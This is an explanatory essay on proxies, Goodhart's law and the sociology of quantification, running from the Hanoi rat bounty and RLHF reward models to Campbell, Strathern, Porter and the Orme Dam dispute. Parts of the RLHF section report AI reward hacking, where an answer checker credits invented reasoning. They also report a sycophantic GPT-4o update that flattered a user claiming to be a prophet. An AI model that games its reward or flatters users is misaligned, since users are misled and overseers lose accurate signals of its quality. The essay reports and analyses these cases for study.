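# Proxies and True Objectives: The Sociology of Quantification and Goodhart's Law in AI Alignment

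## What does it mean to say that a measure has drifted from its true objective?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone rewards or maximises in place of what they want. Governments reward schools for test scores because they cannot observe learning directly, and universities count citations because they have no direct measure of research quality. The popular form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

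AI alignment researchers try to get AI systems to do what their makers or users intend, and they often describe a failure as a system optimising a proxy instead of the true objective. Sociologists and historians of quantification, the production and communication of numbers, have studied similar failures in schools, hospitals, public works and universities. Quantification includes commensuration, which means measuring different things on a common metric. Many of these scholars doubt that the numbers ever represented a settled objective.

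### The Hanoi rat bounty

In 1902 the French officials who ran Hanoi feared that bubonic plague would arrive from southern China. Researchers had recently identified the fleas on rats as carriers, and rats had moved into the sewers the French had just built. In Franceschini's *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, the historian Michael Vann, who pieced the story together from colonial archives, says that the sewer workers refused to hunt rats underground and went on strike. The city offered a reward for each dead rat. According to Gilbert's *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018), officials did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall, so they began paying about a cent for each tail instead.

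A file in the archive at Aix-en-Provence lists the number of rats killed in Hanoi each day from the spring to July. The count starts in the hundreds, often runs between 7,000 and 14,000, and on one day passes 20,000. After about three months, officials discovered live rats without tails just outside the city. People were cutting off the tails, collecting the bounty and releasing the rats to breed. Investigators also found rat farms in the suburban villages and a trade that brought rats to Hanoi from all over northern Vietnam. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the city ended the scheme, people released the farmed rats, which were now worthless, and the rat population surged. The officials had an exact figure for each day's kill but none for the rats still alive, because a running census of sewer rats was not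 feasible.

John and colleagues, who work in neuroscience, economics and biology, use the story to introduce four roles. They find the same roles in about two dozen other cases, including schools and AI systems.

| Role | Definition | Hanoi | Schools | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The part of a system that pursues a goal by giving feedback | The colonial government | Governments and funders | The AI architecture |
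| Goal | The state that the regulator seeks to establish | Fewer rats | Knowledge and skills | Success by ethical means |
| Agent | Whatever the feedback acts on | People who brought in rats or tails | Teachers and schools | Possible strategies |
| Proxy | The output or property by which the regulator judges agents | Corpses, then tails | Test scores and grades | The objective function, a formula whose value the system pushes up |

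A strategy can count as an agent in this vocabulary because an agent need not want anything. Peahens choose mates by their plumage, and the plumage grows more extravagant over the generations without any peacock intending to cheat. John and colleagues therefore prefer the term "proxy failure" to words like "gaming", which imply intent. Proxy failure occurs when a proxy diverges from its goal once the regulator rewards or selects by it, whether the divergence is partial or the relationship collapses.

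The officials could not have paid people for reducing the number of rats, because even a perfect census would not have shown whose work had caused the fall. John and colleagues treat this as an instance of a general limit, that a regulator can only reward what it can observe. A regulator also cannot foresee every way of producing the proxy, just as the officials did not foresee rat farming. It also has to choose between options. Choosing consistently between any two options requires ranking them all, and the usual way to do that is with a single number. John and colleagues concede that not every goal fits such a ranking.

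On their account, a proxy diverges from its goal only when the feedback matters to the agents and there are ways of producing the proxy that do not serve the goal. Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails. Killing a sewer rat and handing in its tail served both the proxy and the goal. Poisoning a nest deep in the sewers would have reduced the number of rats, but the bounty gave nobody a reason to do it because it yielded no tails. Farming rats yielded tails but increased the number of rats. Changing the bounty from corpses to tails made matters worse because a tail, unlike a corpse, does not prove that a rat is dead.

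### Proxy, true objective and optimisation

Alignment researchers usually write the relation between proxy and goal with two functions that score outcomes. The true objective, V, scores each outcome by how good it is, so V(*s*) > V(*t*) means that outcome *s* is better than outcome *t* by the chosen standard. The proxy, U, gives outcomes scores that somebody can observe. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use different notation to describe the general case, in which a regulator has a goal that assigns a real number to every state of a system. The regulator knows too little to act on that goal, so it acts on a metric instead. In the simplest version, it picks a threshold *c* and permits only the states for which U(*s*) ≥ *c*. Raising *c* selects harder on the proxy.

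Optimisation is any process that pushes U upwards, whether by payment, selection or training. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy to collapse, which is a more exact way of saying that a measure has drifted. Between April and July of 1902, the way people obtained rats' tails changed, and so did what could be inferred about the sewers from a delivery of a thousand tails, even though the tails themselves were the same.

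### How developers train a model on a reward

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of a text. After this stage, it continues whatever text it receives, so it may not answer a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave one of Meta's models at this stage the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, then wrote about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar.

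Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback to turn such a program into an assistant. They first train the model on questions paired with good answers. They then show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use a large set of these choices to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how well people would like the answer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

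Developers ask for comparisons because people are inconsistent when they hand out marks, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, and they use a reward model because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. The usual way to get from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score of answer *y* to request *x*. The probability that a person prefers *y* to another answer *y′* is then

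P(*y* over *y′*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*)]))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding ten points to every answer would leave the probabilities unchanged. A reward of seven can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other answers.

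In the last stage, developers maximise the average of *r* minus a penalty, β × D, where D measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Lambert presents the penalty as a guard against over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

The reward is a proxy built on other proxies. The reward model is trained to imitate the choices of the people who made the comparisons. Those people work in a controlled setting, and developers assume that their choices match what users will want later. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that developers use proxies because true human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and because qualities such as truthfulness are hard to define in a simple algorithm. They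 extend the point to mathematics and programming, where developers can replace the reward model with an automatic checker. The checker tests only the final answer, so a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented steps can earn the same reward. Oliver Braganza, who co-wrote the paper on proxy failure, goes further in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), saying that an AI's objective function is "by definition a proxy measure" of what people want from it. If he is right, calling something an objective function already assumes that it stands for something else.

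Writers define the true objective differently. Lambert takes a chatbot's true goal to be satisfying its users, while Wang and colleagues take it to be whatever the developers want. An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic, showed that these goals can differ. Lambert cites a case in which the model congratulated a user who said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". In its early assessment, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because several changes were made at once, the sycophancy can't be attributed to the ratings alone. But a thumbs-up is a user's own judgment, so anyone who says it led the model away from the true objective must mean by that objective something other than what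 users approve of in the moment.

### The standard picture

Most talk of proxies in alignment assumes a picture with three steps.

1. There is a true objective V, which scores the possible outcomes whether or not anyone can write it down.
2. U tracks V at first. Outcomes with a higher U tend to have a higher V, and that is why somebody chose U.
3. Pressure on U separates the two. U goes on rising while V levels off or falls.

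Neth plots this drift in *Against Proxy Optimization* as two curves against optimisation power. The proxy curve keeps rising, while the curve for true utility rises at first and then falls. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in language models to the comparison data used to train the reward model. Strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of answer that were rare in that data. Because the reward model had few such examples to learn from, superficial marks of quality, such as a confident tone, can dominate the score.

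Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, although both produce a good score and a bad result. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, as Lambert describes it, the model gets better at earning reward on both old and new requests, but the reward never quite matched the true objective. More examples of the same kind would help against overfitting but would not by themselves correct the reward.

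John and colleagues claim only that proxies are under pressure to diverge from their objectives. Other forces can hold back that pressure, so a proxy need not fail. For example, a firm whose internal targets lead it to make useless products will lose its customers, and its managers know this. Some proxies also stay informative even while everyone's score inflates.

Research on proxies mostly concerns when U separates from V, how fast, and what prevents it. Researchers usually assume that V exists, and Neth does so openly. His true utility function encodes how to trade one good against another. He sets aside how anyone could settle such trades, because the problem he wants to study arises even if there is a correct way to make them.

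### Three questions about V

One question is whether V is determinate, meaning that there is a fact about which of two outcomes it ranks higher. Lambert imagines a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One answer tells them to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other sympathises, suggests a single run-through and gives them permission to rest. There may be a fact about which answer is better, or only a fact about which one a given labeller picked on a given day. To be determinate, V must rank outcomes even in hard cases like this one, where warmth competes with brevity. It need not assign them a unique set of numbers, since, as Neth points out, multiplying a utility function by any positive constant and adding another constant gives a function that serves just as well.

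Whether the warning about proxies requires a determinate V is a separate question. John and colleagues count science, healthcare and markets among their cases of proxy failure, but acknowledge that the goals there are hard to define and may be a social agreement that keeps changing. They also attribute goals to peahens because doing so explains the findings economically, without claiming that a peahen represents any goal to herself. Perhaps the warning holds in such cases because people can recognise a bad result without being able to rank all results. Or perhaps "divergence" has no meaning without a fixed goal.

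Assuming V can involve a normative commitment, meaning a position on what is good or on who may decide it, whether or not anyone states it. In the usual telling of the Hanoi story, V belongs to the officials, and the villagers who farmed rats appear as the source of the error, though Vann sees them as people resisting colonial rule. With a chatbot, V may belong to the developers, the users, or people who never use the product but live with its effects. A modeller can reply that the symbol V carries no such commitment, since Neth's function can represent moral, aesthetic or prudential value and his argument does not depend on which. But a developer who trains a model has to decide whose comparisons to collect, and the mathematics does not determine that choice.

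## Did Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern assume a true objective?

Charles Goodhart's original sentence was about a relationship between two quantities that economists could measure, and it mentions no objective. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The psychologist Donald Campbell was writing about social statistics in the United States, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audit in British universities, though their sentences are now quoted as versions of the same law. Of the three, Campbell comes closest to describing a proxy that stops tracking something real, but even he did not assume that the real thing was a settled ranking of outcomes.

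### Goodhart and the money supply

Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England. In 1971 the British authorities had adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of the Sydney paper, describes the experience of running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy". His later account of the remark, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), explains what had gone wrong. Central banks' final objective was to control inflation. They could not set it directly, so they adopted an intermediate target, the quantity of money, which they hoped they could manage. Money can be measured in several ways, depending on which kinds of deposit are included, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far kept the most stable relationship with nominal incomes (incomes in current prices), and hence with inflation.

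Suppose that, by one such count, a country has £20 billion of money and a yearly income of £60 billion, so the ratio of income to money, called velocity, is 3. If velocity has stayed near 3 for years, a central bank may expect income to grow by about 5% if it holds money growth to 5%. But when it restrains the deposits in its chosen count, banks and their customers can shift business into deposits outside it. If counted money then grows by 5% while income grows by 12%, velocity rises to 3.2. The bank has hit its target, but the target no longer predicts income. McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge mathematician who collected versions of the law, quotes a reference book's explanation that financial institutions can easily invent new types of asset. Targets for credit had a similar weakness. According to the Bank of England's *Setting monetary objectives*, the assurance officials could draw from one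 credit measure depended in practice on a fairly stable relationship between money and income.

By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart concedes that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed them anyway, but the breakdowns seemed to him most extreme for the counts that central banks had chosen as targets. Some of this may have been an effect of how countries chose the counts. When a country picks the count with the steadiest record, some of that steadiness is luck, which tends not to last. That would explain why the chosen counts lost more of their earlier stability than the others, but not why they would end up less stable than the others. Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation, and he had not expected people to use it seriously.

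Taken literally, the sentence is too strong. Noah Smith, an economics writer quoted in *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*, gives hand-washing as a counterexample. Governments required food workers to wash their hands because hand-washing was associated with less disease, and it still is. Washing removes germs even when a government requires it, whereas the link between one measure of the money supply and income depended on where people kept their deposits, which they could change.

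Goodhart's central bankers did have an objective, but it was unlike V in the standard picture. Statisticians published figures for income and prices, so officials could see the relationship between money and income fail. That failure did not depend on low inflation being the right goal. An economist who put employment first could have looked at the same figures and agreed that the central banks could no longer use money to forecast income.

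*Goodhart's law* also describes a failure on the regulator's side. Authorities that have announced a target want to claim that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by the firms they regulate. The regulator is then pursuing the proxy too, whereas in the standard picture only the agents do so and the regulator keeps to the true objective.

### The Lucas critique

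The economist Robert Lucas published a related argument in 1976, and Goodhart says that his own law contains the core of it. An econometric model is a set of equations fitted to data on how people behaved under past policies. If a government has only ever cut taxes for a year at a time, households may save most of each cut because they know it will end. A model fitted to those years would wrongly predict that households would also save most of a permanent cut, when in fact they would save less of it. In Lucas's words, "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

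Lucas reaches this conclusion from the premise that such models consist of people's "optimal decision rules". He therefore assumes that households and firms have determinate objectives, which explain why they respond to a new policy as they do. The argument does not require the government to have a coherent objective, because a government that changed its policy by drawing lots would upset the equations just as much.

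### Campbell's two laws

Most of Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) concerns experiments and statistical methods for finding out whether a social programme has worked. Towards the end, he states two "pessimistic laws" that he thinks hold at least in the United States. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

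Either law can hold without the other, though people often quote them as one. Campbell reports that the main effect of President Nixon's publicised crackdown on crime was to corrupt the crime rate, because police left some crimes unrecorded and put others into less serious categories. An indicator can be corrupted in this way even if officers patrol as before. The opposite happened in Soviet factories. When planners judged a nail factory by the weight of its output, it made the largest nails, and when they judged it by number, it made the smallest. The factory could report its output honestly and still leave the country short of the nails it needed.

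Police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes that the police solve, show both kinds of corruption. Campbell takes the case from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick. Police under pressure over a low rate could corrupt the indicator by not recording a complaint, or by waiting to record it until they had solved the crime, and nobody had an independent list of complaints to check against. They could also corrupt the justice system by bargaining with a burglar whom they had caught in the act. The more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, the better the clearance rate became and the lighter his sentence. Skolnick believed that many burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed. Calling this a corruption of the justice system is a narrow value judgment, since people who disagree about nearly everything else in criminal justice can agree that a burglar should not serve less time for confessing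 falsely to more burglaries.

Campbell calls his evidence "predominantly anecdotal", and he gives no counts or rates for these cases. His best support for the first law is a comparison from Chicago, which took elaborate precautions against fraud in its elections and hardly any in its census. Yet people there distrusted the vote totals and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. This is only one comparison, and elections differ from censuses in other ways, but it does separate how well officials protect a number from how much depends on it.

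### Whether Campbell needed a real quantity behind the indicator

One of Campbell's examples led to a dispute over whether the measure stood for any goal beyond itself. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school, and were paid according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. They turned out to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Campbell recognised this as operationalism, the doctrine that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. If the contractors were right, the proxy and the true objective were the same thing and could not have diverged.

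Campbell rejects the doctrine that meter readings define the quantities of a theory, which he calls a myth. He points out that people in physics laboratories discover a broken meter partly because they know roughly what it should show. He thinks a test may be a good indicator of general school achievement while teachers aim at general competence, but stops being one when they aim at the test. So he believes in a competence distinct from the score. He is less definite about what that competence includes, since he reports that people were still debating whether contractors could properly tutor pupils on similar questions from other tests.

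The remedy he suggests, with some hesitation, is to use several indicators and to recognise all of them as imperfect. The usual justification can be written as an equation. For each indicator *i*,

*x*ᵢ = *T* + *b*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

where *T* is the true amount, *b*ᵢ is the constant bias of that indicator, and *e*ᵢ is a random error. If the indicators have unrelated biases and errors, their agreement is evidence about *T*, and an indicator that climbs while the others stay put deserves suspicion. A researcher can check police figures for burglary against insurance claims and household surveys, because burglaries happen whether or not the police record them. In that case *T* exists and nobody minds assuming it.

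School quality is a harder case. Suppose reading scores rise while attendance falls and parents' opinions stay the same. Some of these indicators may contain error, or they may measure different things, with no single quantity behind them. The equation assumes the first explanation. An evaluator who averages the three makes a value judgment about how much attendance a point of reading is worth. V. F. Ridgway, whose 1956 paper on performance measures Campbell cites, already doubted that multiple indicators would solve the problem.

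Campbell's advice to evaluators requires less than the equation does. He wants them to collect the judgments of staff, clients and local observers. If those judgments contradict the numbers, evaluators should suspect the numbers until they can explain the conflict, while accepting that the people may also be mistaken. He compares this to correcting an optical illusion with a ruler, where a person rejects one perception by trusting many others, including the perception that the ruler has not changed length. An evaluator needs only a conflict between two sources to start such an inquiry, and does not have to know the truth already.

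Even where *T* exists, it differs from V. A city that knows how many burglaries took place must still decide whether it prefers fewer burglaries or fewer police searches. Campbell gives the example of state laws that required repayment of old-age assistance from the estates of recipients who died owning money or property. Many old people, Campbell writes, would starve themselves rather than lose the homes they hoped to leave to their children. D. C. Baldus studied about 40 cases in which states introduced such laws and about 40 in which states abandoned them, using similar nearby states for comparison. The laws had substantial effects, and Baldus thought them evil precisely because they were effective. Somebody who wanted to save public money could have accepted the same figures and concluded that the laws were good.

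Campbell leaves that kind of disagreement to politics. He sees the evaluator's job as helping a society keep track of changes that its political process has started. He admits that he has not resolved whether evaluation can stay independent of ideology, and he concedes to his critics that broad programmes are often "hopelessly ambiguous as to goals and relevant indicators". He assumes that there are facts about crime and competence that indicators can misrepresent, but not that a programme always has a determinate objective.

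### Who said it first

The observation is older than either law. Campbell cites Peter Blau's research on government offices, where staff judged by the number of cases they handled gave hurried, ineffective interviews, and staff judged by the number of people they placed in jobs concentrated on the easiest applicants. In a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, the sociologist Robert Merton described a more general process he called the displacement of goals. Officials first follow rules as a means to their organisation's ends, and in time following the rules becomes an end in itself. Merton's account does assume an original goal, since otherwise there would be nothing to displace. But he describes a change in what officials want, whereas Goodhart describes a change in a correlation.

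Jerome Ravetz, in *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971), discussed how skilled people can serve their own goals at the expense of their assigned task. He was concerned with tasks whose goals are complex or subtle. It is also hardest to say what a determinate V would be for these tasks.

Jeffery Rodamar argued in the magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell probably has priority over Goodhart, because versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969. Campbell presented a version of his paper at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart spoke in Sydney, though readers who know the paper from its 1979 journal reprint may think Goodhart came first. The historian Alex Csiszar goes back further in a 2020 essay on the gaming of citation counts, whose title includes Merton's "bureaucratic virtuoso", the official who never forgets a rule. The law is about forecasts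 if it comes from Goodhart, corruption if it comes from Campbell, and the way people's aims change if it comes from Merton. On Merton's account, an official whose aims have changed may not see any failure.

### Strathern, Hoskin and the examination mark

Most people now quote Goodhart's law in Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on the spread of audit through British universities. She was following Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and called this Goodhart's law.

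In her next sentence, Strathern explains what she meant by a good measure. The more students and universities expect an upper second-class degree (a 2.1), the less it distinguishes one student from another. If nearly every applicant for a job has a 2.1, an employer learns little from seeing one. This would be true even if every student had worked harder and learned more, so in her example a proxy can fail as a measure without diverging from its goal.

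Hoskin's larger argument is about where such goals come from. According to Strathern, Cambridge began to rate students by written and oral examination in the mid-1700s, and in 1792 somebody proposed marking every answer numerically so that the examiners could declare the best candidate "Number One". Once people could measure performance, they could set targets for it, and *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* includes her conclusion that measurement brought with it "a new morality of attainment".

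Philosophers since David Hume have distinguished what is from what ought to be. A mark of 70 records how one candidate did. When a university publishes the mark and expects next year's candidates to reach it, the mark also becomes a standard for how they should do. Strathern reports Hoskin's view that combining "is" and "ought" in this way, along with written and numerically marked examinations, produced the modern idea of accountability, in which an institution has to answer for its results and the measure of those results is already the standard they have to meet.

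Hoskin's history reverses the order of the standard picture, in which somebody wants V and chooses U to stand for it. The examiners first introduce U, and people then come to want something new. For example, a candidate cannot aim to beat last year's marks until examiners give marks. If part of the objective came into being with the marks, it would be a mistake to ask which earlier objective they were failing to track.

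Strathern does think that audit threatens something of value. She writes that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". Teaching assessors, for example, examined a department's procedures for teaching rather than what its students knew. Research assessors gave credit for a good "research culture" and so confused the quality of research with the quality of the department. She compares this to giving candidates marks for bringing their pencils to the exam. The joke depends on readers seeing that bringing pencils deserves no marks, and they can see this without being able to rank every possible university from best to worst.

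### How the law acquired a true goal

McIntyre wrote in 2000 that Strathern had restated the law "more succinctly and more generally". Her version is certainly more general, since it replaces Goodhart's "regularity" with a "measure" and his "control purposes" with a "target". The change also allows for an objective. A regularity holds between two things that an economist can name, whereas a measure has to be a measure of something, and Strathern leaves the reader to supply what that is.

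In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant, writing partly for AI alignment researchers, supplied the missing objective, a scoring function that they call the regulator's "true goal". Goodhart had described the collapse of a relationship between money and income, both of which appeared in official statistics. In the new version, the relationship that breaks down is between a proxy and a function that the regulator cannot look up. The law also now covered cases in which nobody changes their behaviour, since one of their four mechanisms requires only that the proxy contain random error and that somebody select for high scores.

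They acknowledged the change in a footnote, which gives Goodhart's 1975 wording and says that their categories do not match what the earlier writers discussed, because none of those writers had formally defined their terms. The function lets a researcher calculate how far the goal falls short of the proxy under given conditions, which was not possible with Goodhart's remark about British banking. But the calculation assumes that the function exists, so it cannot be evidence that a regulator has a goal of that kind.

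Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says that both Goodhart and Campbell implicitly assumed a coherent and understood goal, and gives cases in which that assumption fails. The members of a committee may have incompatible goals, so that no metric tracks all of them. Education is supposed to produce satisfied people, employable workers, curious minds and informed citizens, and these aims often conflict. Manheim's claim is partly true of Campbell, who thought that test scores reflected an underlying competence but also admitted that many programmes had no clear goal. Goodhart's central bankers did have a coherent goal, which was to control inflation, but his law would have held even if they had been unable to agree on one, because people would still have moved their deposits.

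## What do numbers do besides stand in for a goal?

Goodhart's central bankers watched the money supply to forecast income, and Campbell's evaluators used test scores to learn about competence. Both groups used a number as evidence about something else. Historians and sociologists of quantification have found that people also adopt numbers for other reasons, such as defending their decisions against distrustful critics or comparing options that have no obvious basis for comparison. A number can serve these purposes even if nobody could say which true objective it stands for.

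For a long time, few sociologists studied this subject. In 2008, Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens complained that their colleagues had left it to accountants, anthropologists and historians. Berman and Hirschman (2018) report in *The Sociology of Quantification* that this has clearly changed.

### Numbers where trust is missing

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter argues that officials and professionals give up their own judgement in favour of rules and figures because outsiders distrust them. When an engineer approves a canal on his own judgement, opponents can accuse him of doing a friend a favour, but if he has followed a published formula, they have to find fault with the formula. Porter describes quantitative rigour as "a defense against suspicions of ideological bias or, worse, corruption", in a passage that Espeland (1994) quotes in *Legally Mediated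 Identity*.

Porter supports this by comparing professions. He finds that secure professions resisted strict rules, although the most skilled and secure should have adopted them first if experts adopted rules for their accuracy. In 1853 a committee of the British Parliament wanted a uniform way to tell whether a life insurance company was sound. The actuaries, whose trade was calculation, replied that this took an actuary's experience and discretion. In nineteenth-century France, the state's bridge and road engineers calculated the costs and benefits of public works with some sophistication, but they had little need to bind themselves to a fixed method because they came from an elite school and few outsiders could challenge them. American engineers did similar calculations for a suspicious Congress, and their methods became strict rules. Porter chose these few professions himself, and the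 comparison is evidence about why people adopt rules, not about whether the resulting figures are accurate.

### The Army engineers and the benefit–cost ratio

Porter's main American case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds levees, dams and harbours. According to his chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so it had little reason to standardise its methods. In 1927 Congress told the Corps to study every major river basin in the country, and its reports included some figures for benefits and costs. The Flood Control Act of 1936 then required a formal comparison of the two. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) quotes Porter's remark that Congress was trying "to control its own bad habits".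 One such habit was members voting for each other's local projects regardless of merit.

An invented levee shows what the calculation involves. Suppose the levee would cost $10 million and prevent $600,000 of flood damage a year for fifty years. Analysts count money saved decades from now for less than money saved today, so they discount each year's saving at an interest rate *r*:

Benefits = 600,000/(1 + *r*) + 600,000/(1 + *r*)² + … + 600,000/(1 + *r*)⁵⁰

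At a discount rate of 3%, the levee's benefits come to about $15.4 million, or 1.54 times the cost. At 7%, they come to about $8.3 million, or 0.83 times the cost, and the levee fails the test even though the river is the same. Somebody has to choose the rate, and the choice matters enough that the Congressional Research Service wrote a report on it, *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects*.

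Suppose one member of Congress wants the levee for farmers in her district, and another wants a deeper harbour in his. Neither cares about the other's project, and each would suspect a Corps officer who simply picked one. They can still agree that no project goes to a vote unless its benefits exceed its costs, and that the Corps must use the same discount rate for every project. Each accepts these rules because they also bind the other, and because they provide an explanation for disappointed constituents. The two members can then agree on which projects to drop without agreeing on what public works are for. *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (Porter, 2007) describes the aim as a kind of public rationality in a "highly impersonal form".

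The two members need a number that neither of them can manipulate. A method that overstated every project's benefits by the same tenth would serve that purpose about as well as an accurate one. Timmermans and Epstein (2010) describe standards as attempts to make the world equivalent across cultures, times and places. Such uniformity can be worth having even when the standard itself is poor.

Around 1940 powerful opponents began to contest the Corps's figures. Utility companies disliked competition from public hydropower, and railroads disliked losing freight to government-funded waterways. The Corps also fought with the Bureau of Reclamation and the Department of Agriculture, which had their own ways of valuing projects. The agencies tried to negotiate common methods, and when that failed they looked to economics for a justification. Porter stresses that engineers practised cost–benefit analysis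 before economists took it up. As with Hoskin's examination marks, the number came first, and economists later supplied a theory of what it measured.

Such a number does not always settle the dispute, because a shared formula can replace a shared objective only while the parties accept the formula. In the Chehalis Basin in Washington state, people have fought over flood control for more than a century. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that benefit–cost analysis failed to calm the dispute and even added to the deadlock, and calls the basin a typical case. This is consistent with Porter's account, in which the Corps's own figures became bitterly controversial once its opponents had the means to challenge them.

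### Marking and commensurating

Espeland and Stevens (2008) distinguish numbers that mark from numbers that commensurate. The 12 on the front of a bus marks a route. Passengers use it to find the right bus, but route 12 is not three times route 4, and the company could swap the two numbers without changing the service. A load of 12 tonnes, however, is three times a load of 4 tonnes. Their earlier paper, *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), defines commensuration as the comparison of different things on a common metric, which turns differences of kind into differences of amount. A reward model commensurates a sympathetic answer and a brisk one when it scores both on a single scale. Anyone who writes down a V that scores every outcome has commensurated all of them.

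Their 2008 essay also compares numbers with speech acts. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people use speech to do things as well as to describe them. A registrar who says "I pronounce you married" is marrying the couple, and it would be odd to ask whether the sentence is accurate. Espeland and Stevens argue that people also do things by producing numbers. When the Corps publishes a ratio of 1.54, it describes the levee and also makes it eligible for a vote, which a student who calculated the same ratio for homework could not do.

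Austin's speech acts can fail for reasons unrelated to truth, as when the person conducting a wedding has no authority to do so. A Corps ratio can also fail because somebody skipped a required step, even if the estimate was good. The terms "proxy" and "true objective" can capture a number's inaccuracy, but not this kind of failure.

### Orme Dam

Espeland and Stevens treat commensuration as a form of power and see political stakes in calling something incommensurable, meaning that it has no common measure with other things. Espeland had seen this firsthand during a year as a social analyst on a federal study of Orme Dam. For more than forty years, the Bureau of Reclamation had wanted to build it where the Salt and Verde rivers meet in Arizona. The dam would have flooded most of the Fort McDowell reservation, where the Yavapai had lived since 1903 on a small part of their ancestral land.

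Espeland reports that the bureau's documents from the first thirty years of planning do not mention the Yavapai. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 forced the bureau to consider them by requiring federal agencies to assess the effects of their plans and compare alternatives, including doing nothing. In 1976 the bureau's consultants argued that the Yavapai would probably survive forced relocation because they had survived it before. This argument helped mobilise opposition to the dam.

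The bureau began a much larger study in 1978. Its designers were planners, sociologists and biologists whom the bureau had hired because of the new law, and they worked in an agency that engineers had always run. They chose a framework based on rational choice theory, hoping that it would restore public confidence and make decisions more democratic. Espeland sees this as a vivid illustration of Porter's argument. The analysts priced the economic effects of each plan, turned people's preferences into numbers through a scheme of trade-offs, and combined the social effects in a "Social Well Being Account" by rating and weighting them. In simplified form, a plan *p* receives the score

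W(*p*) = *w*₁*x*₁(*p*) + *w*₂*x*₂(*p*) + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ(*p*)

where each *x* is a rating of one kind of effect and each *w* is the weight that the analysts give it. Suppose that they rate the removal of the Yavapai at −10 with a weight of 6, flood protection at +8 with a weight of 5, and the water supply at +7 with a weight of 3. The dam then scores −60 + 40 + 21 = 1, which narrowly beats the 0 for doing nothing. If the analysts raise the weight on the removal to 7, the dam loses. But whatever weight they choose, a large enough benefit to somebody else will make up for the removal.

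The Yavapai rejected that last assumption. "The land is our mother," a teenager told Espeland. "You don't sell your mother." Some planners mistook such refusals for bargaining over the price. In Espeland's account, the Yavapai understood themselves through their relationship to that particular land, where their ancestors had lived and were buried, so neither money nor other land could replace it. They thought it immoral even to put a price on it. An analyst may see an estimated price as neutral information, but to the Yavapai it implied that the land was something one could sell.

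The bureau's framework also could not take history into account, because it compared plans by their future consequences. In February 1875 the government marched about 1,400 people, most of them Yavapai, some 200 miles through winter mountains to an Apache reservation, although it had promised that they could stay where they were forever. Many died on the way. In September 1981 nearly a hundred residents of Fort McDowell, about a quarter of the community, walked 32 miles through the desert to the state capitol to protest against the dam, and named their march after the first one. The march of 1875 had happened whichever plan the government chose, so including it in the formula would change every plan's score by the same amount and leave the differences between them unchanged.

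Espeland concedes that analysts could have given the land more weight because of this history, and the final social report of 1981 did use it to justify a large weight. She objects that hardly anyone could interpret history in that form. A reader who sees a large weight learns nothing about a broken promise. In the overall summary, the analysts compared the relocation of Native Americans with that of other residents, which made the two seem more alike than the Yavapai thought they were.

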